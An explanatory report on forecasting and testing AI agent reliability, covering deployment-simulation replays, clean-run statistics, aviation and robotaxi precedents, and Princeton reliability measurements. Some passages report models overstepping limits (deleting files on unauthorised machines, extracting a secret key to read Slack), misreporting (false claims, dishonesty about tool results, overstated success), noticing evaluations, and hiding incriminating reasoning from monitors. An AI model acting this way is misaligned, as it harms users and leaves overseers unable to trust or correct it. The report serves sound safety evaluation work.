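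| Stating facts its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues correctly forecast that dishonesty about tool results would triple. They were badly wrong about what they call calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. They forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. Their forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.

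A developer who compared the 20 forecasts with GPT-5.2's actual rates would have expected eight rates to change by a factor of at least 1.5, but only five of them moved in the expected direction.

Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that deployment simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast with

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

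where p is the forecast rate, N the number of replies checked and K the number the grader flagged. A lower score means that the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It won 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, and only 3 of the 9 whose rates did not.

The average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Deployment simulation would have had the better average without the category of claims described as untrue in the model's own reasoning, and would have lost by much more without the tool-results category. The result is weak evidence that the method is no better than assuming no change, but nobody has yet shown that it is better overall.

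The comparison with difficult prompts is also less secure than it appears. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, beat the difficult prompts in 7 of 9 categories, but chance could easily explain their lead in average score (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts won 8 of 9, with much stronger statistical support (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the difficult-prompts method, which reduced the wins to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). Because of that timing, they don't count the corrected result as confirmation.

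### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also took conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 after its release and replayed them with the same model. The model and the conversations are then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate comes from the replay or from chance.

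Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it replies to openings from its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error of the forecast. On the right, the first ratio is the error from changed conversations, and the second is the error from an unfaithful replay. These two errors can cancel out. If the replay halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast looks perfect by luck.

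The replay caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. If the replay had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay's errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

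That is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users ask. But conversations also change while the same model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from a long period of past use, and now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

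### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. Suppose the old refund agent looked up an order in March and paid the refund. If the new model looks up the same order today, it will find that the airline has already paid. The airline also can't give an untested model access to the live payment system, because the replay could then cause the harm it was meant to predict.

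Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record, so that a repeated tool call gets the same answer as before, including any temporary fault
- a copy of the program's files as they stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
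- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses
- access to online services that allows it to read but not change anything.

For the refund agent, these might be the old conversation, a copy of the order database from that day, a log of typical replies from the payment tool, and permission to read the flight schedule.

Williams and colleagues tested how realistic the simulations were by showing a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same job and asking which was real. If the judge can't tell them apart, it should pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

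That near-perfect score should be treated with some caution because the researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge, though they strengthened the judge as well. For later models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%. A realistic simulation can also be inaccurate. For example, a simulated payment tool could return a plausible refund record with the wrong amount. A better check is whether the replay reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work, its rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

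The original record is least useful when the new model takes different steps from the old one. If the new agent looks up the payment history and the old one never did, the record has no result to return. Yet these differences are often what testers most want to find.

### Later forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared a simulation using the new model with one using GPT-5.5, instead of with real rates. This removes any error that affects both simulations equally. OpenAI forecast that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. The replay also showed no calculator hacking, but the method had recently missed about 95% of it, so this is weak reassurance unless the revised software is better at reproducing it.

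In the replay of employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model, which is good evidence that the method can work for agents. In one case from real use, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted files on them by force.

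OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the actual rates because it had changed its simulation software too much. Without that check, the method loses its main advantage over ordinary tests. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old software and graders until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the two models were equally prone to it, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. In one of Astra's 34 cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

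However, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The 0.76% comes from a mixture of models, so it isn't directly comparable, and OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's difficulty in telling real work from simulated work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But excluding those tasks removes only awareness that appears in the written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

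That also affects the count of flags, because the monitor relies on the reasoning to judge misbehaviour. Some of Astra's apparent improvement may therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect. This is more of a concern for the milder flags than for the most destructive actions, such as deleting data, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor would usually catch from the actions alone. The milder flags, many of them for overstated confidence or success, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

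So the claim that replay avoids evaluation awareness is well supported for chats with GPT-5.2 but not for coding agents built on newer models.

### A version with public conversations

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its compilers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

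The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. They picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on the honesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

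An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations to find out roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common, but not to detect a 50% rise in one of them. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. And it contains only chats, so it gives no evidence about whether public data would work for agents.

### Limits for an airline's agent

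An airline with logs of its own agent's conversations is better placed to replay real conversations than an outside auditor. An airline launching its first agent has no such logs and would have to start from conversations with its human staff, whom customers may have talked to quite differently than they would to an agent.

The replay also covers only one reply at a time. For a coding agent, one reply can include a long stretch of work with many tool calls, but a refund conversation goes back and forth. Suppose the new model tends to skip the identity check. The replay can catch this at the message where the check is due, but it ends before the omission has any consequences. A replay that starts two messages later uses a conversation in which the old model had already done the check, so the new model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. In early experiments,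 Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but they don't report a separate result for agents, whose early actions can change a database. A longer replay would also need a simulated user to answer the new model.

Old conversations can't show how people will use something new. If the airline lets its agent book hotels as well, no past customer will have asked for a refund on a hotel room. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence about changes this large in what a model can do.

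Replaying conversations also can't detect rare failures. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate it could detect in its own experiments was about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 refund conversations a day and five customer messages in each would see a failure about every 40 days. If the airline had fewer conversations to replay, it could detect only failures more common than that. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping other tests for rare and catastrophic failures.

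The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested even less than the forecasts. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran it afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. They found no other new misbehaviour of this kind in the conversations they studied, so they could test the audit on only this one case.

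Finally, all 20 categories concern misbehaviour, and none covers whether the model did the job correctly. A refund agent that misapplied the policy politely and honestly would pass all of them. OpenAI says that the method could forecast any property of a model's behaviour. An airline could regenerate each reply five times to measure consistency on real requests. It could also add a grader for correct refunds, but real conversations aren't labelled with the right answers, so someone would first have to work out what each customer was owed.

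## The case that tests before release cannot be enough

Any kind of test, not just replay, can miss rare failures. Some engineers conclude that no practical test can show that a system is reliable enough for critical work, so part of the evidence has to come from real use. They made this argument about aircraft software long before anyone built agents from language models.

### How many clean runs it takes

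Suppose the refund agent fails on a share p of requests, and a tester runs it on n requests drawn at random from real demand. The chance that it succeeds on all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the tester wants to know the highest failure rate that is still believable. By the usual 95% standard, that is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

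p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Engineers often count reliability in "nines" (99.9% is three nines), and demonstrating each extra nine takes ten times as many runs.

| Reliability to show | Failure rate | Clean runs needed | Same number of real requests, at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | Under a third of a day |
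| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300 days |

An agent that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. Even an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs.

These numbers are large but can be feasible. If a simulated refund conversation takes five minutes and the tester runs a hundred at a time, 300,000 runs take about ten days. It is harder to make the runs independent and the requests resemble real ones.

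### Why repeating a few tasks doesn't help much

Suppose an agent always mishandles 1% of the kinds of customer request it receives and always gets the rest right. A tester who runs 26 tasks 115 times each will have 2,990 runs, but there is a 0.99²⁶, or 77%, chance that all 26 tasks are of kinds the agent handles correctly. The tester will therefore probably see no failures and report a failure rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

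In that example the repeats add nothing, and the tester really has 26 observations, which support a bound of about 11%. If failures were pure chance and equally likely on every task, all 2,990 runs would count. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cases in between. With m runs per task, and a correlation of ρ between the results of two runs of the same task, n runs are worth about

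n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,990 runs are worth about 52.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Two runs of one agent have far more in common than two programs by different teams.

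A tester who wants to bound the failure rate should therefore run 3,000 different requests once each, and repeat requests only to measure consistency. Unfortunately, new requests take more work than repeats, because somebody has to work out the right answer to each one.

### Aircraft software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this sort of calculation to flight control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. A tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure, and one with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years.

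Engineers hoped to get round this by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting future improvement from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

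Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing has diminishing returns because it finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

They also give a more intuitive version of the 3/n bound. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it work for some period without failing. That observer should give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. Restated in requests, the chance that the next m succeed after n successes is

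n / (n + m)

So if the refund agent passes 3,000 simulated requests and then handles 1,000 real ones a day, the airline should expect a 25% chance of a failure on the first day and a 50% chance within three days. An observer who had good reasons for confidence before the test can expect better. But Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer can reach very high confidence after a short test only if they were nearly that confident already.

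Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that a tester can run quickly. If their system handled one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 months. They thought this exception was of little use because flight computers don't fit it. But it does fit a refund agent, which gets about one request every minute and a half, and a tester can run thousands of copies of the agent at once. A refund agent also doesn't need to reach one failure in a billion.

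Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They pointed out that faster computers had made enormous tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether the simulated environment and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. Suppose the airline's grader catches only half of all wrong refunds. Then 300,000 clean runs support a bound of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If the grader also flags 1 correct run in 1,000 by mistake, someone has to read about 300 false alarms before calling the record clean. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

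### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the calculation above, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If some deaths did occur, measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

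Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever developers did. They recommended that regulators write rules designed to change as evidence came in.

By September 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered 271 million miles without a driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated that a fleet with no deaths would need to drive, and about a thirtieth of what a precise estimate would take. Evidence on more common accidents came much sooner. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes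 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo publishes its own injury rates with 95% intervals, and gives separate figures only for cities where its cars have driven far enough for a comparison.

This history supports both sides. Nobody could have collected 271 million miles before release, so the sceptics were right that the best evidence would come from use. But Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a few million miles could settle the question for injuries and ordinary crashes. The airline can similarly find out before release whether its agent gets 1 refund in 100 wrong, and probably 1 in 1,000, but not whether it does something disastrous once in ten million.

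### Searching for failures

One reply is that testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. They can rewrite requests repeatedly, each time keeping the version that brings the agent closest to a mistake. If the agent mishandles tickets issued on 29 February, a good search might find the problem in an afternoon, while a random sample of 3,000 requests would contain only about two such tickets on average.

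Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a failure because it varied the wrong thing or stopped too early, or it can find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it. The search therefore does not measure the failure rate, whether or not it finds a failure.

As with tool failures, the airline can sometimes get the missing number from its own records, here by counting the tickets it issued on 29 February. But many failures have no trigger that anyone can recognise in the records.

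### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, propose a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A single run shows only success or failure, so the tester runs the same request many times. The share of runs that fail measures the request's risk, even if it nearly always succeeds. Most of the danger in a large release comes from the few riskiest requests, and the method predicts how risky those will be.

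Suppose the tester measures 1,000 refund requests and finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 fail at least 0.1% of the time and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of requests tends to divide the logarithm for the riskiest request by a constant factor, here 1.5. The next two values are −3.1 and −2.0, so the riskiest request in 10,000 should fail about 5% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest requests rather than joining two points.

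They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% did, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Some forecasts were therefore far off, though mostly when both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

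A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, of the kind a business might write for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers concede that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

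The method needs several assumptions:

- Requests in use come from the same mix as requests in the test.
- Risk keeps rising along the same curve beyond the range that anyone has measured. The largest extrapolation they checked was a factor of 1,000.
- The ten riskiest requests in the sample are typical, since a different sample would give a different line.

I would expect the second to give the most trouble with agents.

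Tests on other dates show no sign of a bug that affects only tickets issued on 29 February. Every other request has a failure probability of zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

The method is also expensive to use on agents, because measuring 1,000 requests a hundred times each takes 100,000 runs. Even then, the tester can't fit the line if fewer than ten of the requests ever fail. When Jones and colleagues had this problem, they raised the number of samples per request from 100 to 500. The forecast requires many repeated runs of the same requests, which count for little towards the 3/n bound.

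### Staged release and other safeguards

Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options when nobody can demonstrate that a system is as reliable as required. Its owner can decide not to use it, use it while admitting that confidence in it is limited, or set a less demanding requirement for its early period of use. They wanted people to debate that choice openly, as a question of acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

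Staged release is a practical form of the third course. The airline might begin by having the agent draft decisions on live requests while staff make every payment. It could then let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 alone, and later refunds of up to $500. The airline can use the 3/n bound to decide when to raise the limit. After n requests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the next n similar requests will bring no more than about three failures on average. If no mistake can cost more than $50, the expected loss over those requests is at most about $150. But evidence from small refunds doesn't carry over to large ones, because customers with expensive tickets bring different problems.

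If a person must approve an agent's actions and catches nine in ten of its mistakes, reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, for example. This holds only if the reviewer reads the thousandth request as carefully as the first. Undoing an agent's actions can limit the harm from failures but doesn't prevent them, and some actions can't be undone. An airline can cancel a voucher, but it can't give back a seat that it has since sold to someone else.

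The Princeton University researchers recommend incident reports modelled on those in American aviation, where staff report problems anonymously in a standard form. Each report about an agent would also record which property had failed, such as consistency or predictability. Pooling the reports would reveal rare failures much sooner. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests would occur about every hundred days at one airline, but about once a day across a hundred such airlines.

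They also want companies to monitor agents for warning signs, such as a sudden change in how often an agent calls its tools. They list this as a subject for research, so companies shouldn't rely on it yet. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest request seen so far, which would show whether a release is getting closer to a serious failure.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. The only direct evidence that a fix is harmless is a long record without failures since the fix. A new model changes far more than a bug fix does, so a cautious airline would retest after each model update and restart its count of clean runs from zero.

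These safeguards work only if the first failure is survivable. They suit refunds, where the first failure costs a few hundred dollars, but are poorly suited to tasks where a single failure could kill people. The limits of testing are also no excuse for a company to hardly test at all. Three hundred runs are easy to do, and if none fails, they are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

### Agents that assist and agents that act alone

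How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the output, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but when an agent wrongly denies a customer's refund, nobody reviews the decision first. The researchers think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts on its own.

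The Princeton University researchers expect agents that act alone in critical infrastructure, or whose failure could be catastrophic for the public, to need three to five nines of reliability. They wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close. They consider it implausible that, without research aimed at reliability, agents will reach that level in the few years a straight-line projection might suggest, because each further nine is much harder to reach than the last.

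They don't derive the range, which is very wide. At 1,000 tasks a day, three nines means an average of one failure a day, and five nines means one every hundred days. What counts as a failure also matters. Five nines might be excessive for polite wording and far too low for opening a dam.

Their tests are also much too small to certify such an agent if one appeared. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks and 165 general research tasks five times each, for 955 runs. A perfect score on all of them would not establish even 99.9% reliability. Tests of this size can show that an agent falls short, which is what they have done so far.

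### Thresholds for release

Rabanser and colleagues propose that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, but they suggest no figures. Official rules and advice don't give testers a target number either. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient "as possible", and the cyber agencies of five countries advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. The Princeton University researchers remarked that the field has no agreed way to measure agents' reliability beyond accuracy, and asked NIST to standardise reliability tests and publish guidance on how much reliability different uses need.

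Older industries set numerical limits on failure. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the strictest level of one international safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. For the systems that shut down British nuclear reactors in an emergency, the requirement was at most one failure in ten million demands at Sizewell B, and one in a billion for a later design.

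A reliability figure is of limited use if nobody can check it. Littlewood and Strigini summed up one aviation standard's approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because no one could prove the software met it, certifying the software by another, insufficient method. Some called this summary a caricature. Instead of verifying the figure, certifiers often check whether the developer followed good practice. But engineers who used the international standard could not agree on what following its recommended practices proved about the finished system.

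A threshold for the refund agent could avoid this by specifying the test along with the number. The airline might require the agent to make no forbidden payments on 3,000 different requests drawn at random from last quarter's traffic. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but an agent ten times better than required would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing at most one failure in 4,750 requests would give the same confidence, and that agent would fail only 8% of the time. After a model update, the airline would need to draw new requests, because developers may by then have adjusted the agent to pass the old ones.

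## Whether more capable agents are more reliable

The airline might not need thresholds if it could wait for a better model. New models come out every few months, and each tends to get more tasks right than the last. Waiting is a sound plan only if an agent that gets more tasks right also becomes more consistent, more robust and easier to predict.

### The case that capability is enough

An agent that handles every request correctly gives the same result each time, copes with every rewording, and can truthfully report full confidence. An agent that is nearly perfect gets much of this benefit too. If the refund agent is right 99% of the time on average, its outcome consistency is at least 0.96 and its pass^5 is at least 95%, however its mistakes are spread.

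Many reliability failures also look like ordinary mistakes. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a travel-booking agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". They count this as a lack of robustness, but a model that understood English better wouldn't make this mistake.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, concludes that a stronger model mainly improves reliability. The researchers ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Most of Sol's advantage therefore came from solving, on all three runs, cases that Luna solved on only one or two.

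*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar link from 8,000 runs with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent. A model was right 82–87% of the time on tasks where it used at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41–65% where it used four or more. Hard tasks were an exception. A model behaved consistently on them in 61 cases, and the grader marked 52 of those wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in unexpected wording, but the model still repeated a mistake in more than half of the 61 cases.

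Rabanser and colleagues discuss the claim that more capable agents are more reliable as an objection to their work. They agree that a perfect agent would be reliable, just as a classifier that makes no errors can't treat one group of people worse than another. But they call the point "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

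The part about harder benchmarks is a weak reply for an airline, because refund requests don't get harder as models improve. If a future agent handles 99.9% of them correctly, its inconsistency on some harder test matters little to the airline. The reply is stronger for a company that gives its agents harder work as soon as they master the old work.

### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They published the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

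Each agent attempted the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The answer to a GAIA task is a short fact, but finding it may take web searches, a spreadsheet and some programming. The easiest tasks need one or two steps and the hardest need six or more. People typically get over 90% right.

To calculate their twelve measures, the researchers ran every task five times as written, and again with rewordings, changed data formats and injected faults.

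Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose much less. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. One possible reason is that τ-bench offers a few tools with predictable effects, while a GAIA agent has to cope with the open web. The results differed a lot between properties:

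| Property | Result for newer or stronger models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, and smaller models often do as well as larger ones or better |
| Trajectory consistency | Agents choose similar actions each time but vary their order |
| Resource consistency | Costs still vary widely, especially on GAIA |
| Calibration | Clearly better, with Claude models the best |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA, and worse in some recent models |
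| Fault and environment robustness | Close to 1 for most models, old or new |
| Prompt robustness | Very uneven, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Compliance | Far fewer broken rules, with the most capable models the best |

Agents cope with a failed server but not with a casually worded request, perhaps partly because the fault test was easy. The testing software seems to have retried most failed calls itself. Rewording requests also did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. τ-bench's airline agent has only a few sensible sequences of actions, so a slight misreading often does no damage, but on GAIA's open-web tasks it can start the agent on the wrong search.

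The gain in discrimination on τ-bench is of limited use. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether an agent's accuracy would rise if it dropped the tasks it was least confident about. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better this way than by dropping tasks at random, and only modestly.

The gain in compliance matters more to an airline, but wrong charges and refunds are still the agents' most common violation.

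### Reliability scores compared with accuracy

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes one set of scores for each of 15 agents. Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the agents, which looks like strong support for the view that greater capability makes agents more reliable.

It doesn't contradict Rabanser and colleagues, whose claim is about the size of the gains. The agent with the lowest overall reliability, 0.69, has an accuracy of 17%, and the one with the highest, 0.87, has an accuracy of 75%. But accuracy and reliability have no common unit, so comparing how steeply they rise means little. It is fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. By that measure, the second agent is 70% closer than the first in accuracy and 58% closer in reliability. So reliability does lag, but by much less than it appears to in the raw scores.

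The high correlation is also partly built into the formula. About three quarters of the rise in overall reliability with accuracy comes from the Brier score, which partly measures accuracy itself. The separate measures have these correlations with accuracy:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
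| Prompt robustness | 0.12 |

With only 15 agents, the last two figures could easily be due to chance. The low figure for prompt robustness fits the AgentPerturb results, in which a model's score on unaltered tasks poorly predicted its performance on altered ones.

Outcome consistency correlates only weakly with accuracy, partly because very weak agents score well on it. An agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.80, about the same as one with 79% accuracy, because it fails most tasks every time. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that is right half the time. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models are often less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but some smaller models may look consistent only because they keep failing the same tasks.

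A rough correction is to compare how often two runs of a task disagree with how often they would if every task were equally hard for that agent. With C for outcome consistency and a for accuracy, this ratio is

(1 − C) / [4a(1 − a)]

The ratio is 0.20–0.29 for the four most accurate agents and 0.27–0.45 for the other eleven. The most accurate agents therefore seem to be more consistent than expected from their accuracy alone, which is some evidence that more capable agents are more reliable.

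The scores also support the Princeton reply that agents with similar accuracy can have different weaknesses. Here are four of the agents:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The agent with 50.3% accuracy varies more from run to run than the one with 52.8%, but handles rewording far better. The most accurate agent would make the fewest mistakes for an airline but give it almost no help in finding them, because its discrimination is only 0.54, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

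### Weaknesses of the experiment

The evidence comes from only two benchmarks and includes only 26 τ-bench tasks. If an agent passes one of these tasks on three of five runs instead of all five, its outcome consistency falls by about 0.04, which is larger than many of the gaps between models.

Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a scaffold can change reliability a lot. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested three tiers of GPT-5.6 twice on each of 87 programming and system administration tasks. The weakest, Luna, passed 50.6% of tasks on both attempts, compared with 55.2% for Terra and 64.4% for Sol, so the stronger models were more reliable. They then had the scaffold insert instructions or block actions where agents had gone wrong before. This raised Sol's figure to 73.6%, as large a gain as the step from Terra to Sol, while the share of tasks it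 solved at least once changed by only 1.2 points. In a randomised comparison, agents with these interventions succeeded on 61% of eligible tasks, compared with 39% without them and 36% with sham messages at the same moments. Agarwal and Jain, who work at Failproof AI, built the interventions from failures they had already seen, so an airline should expect less help with new kinds of failure. Even so, the result is good evidence that reliability can improve a lot without a more capable model.

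Faults in a scaffold can distort the measurements too. Before the final version of the experiment, researchers at Princeton University found that missing software had made agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file. They also found three ways agents could get the answers, including through copies of the benchmark on public websites. Like a wrong answer key, either fault can make an agent look perfectly consistent. The researchers fixed these problems, but similar ones could exist in any test of this kind.

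GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged whether models up to two years newer broke rules. It may have missed subtle violations by the strongest agents, which would exaggerate the improvement in compliance.

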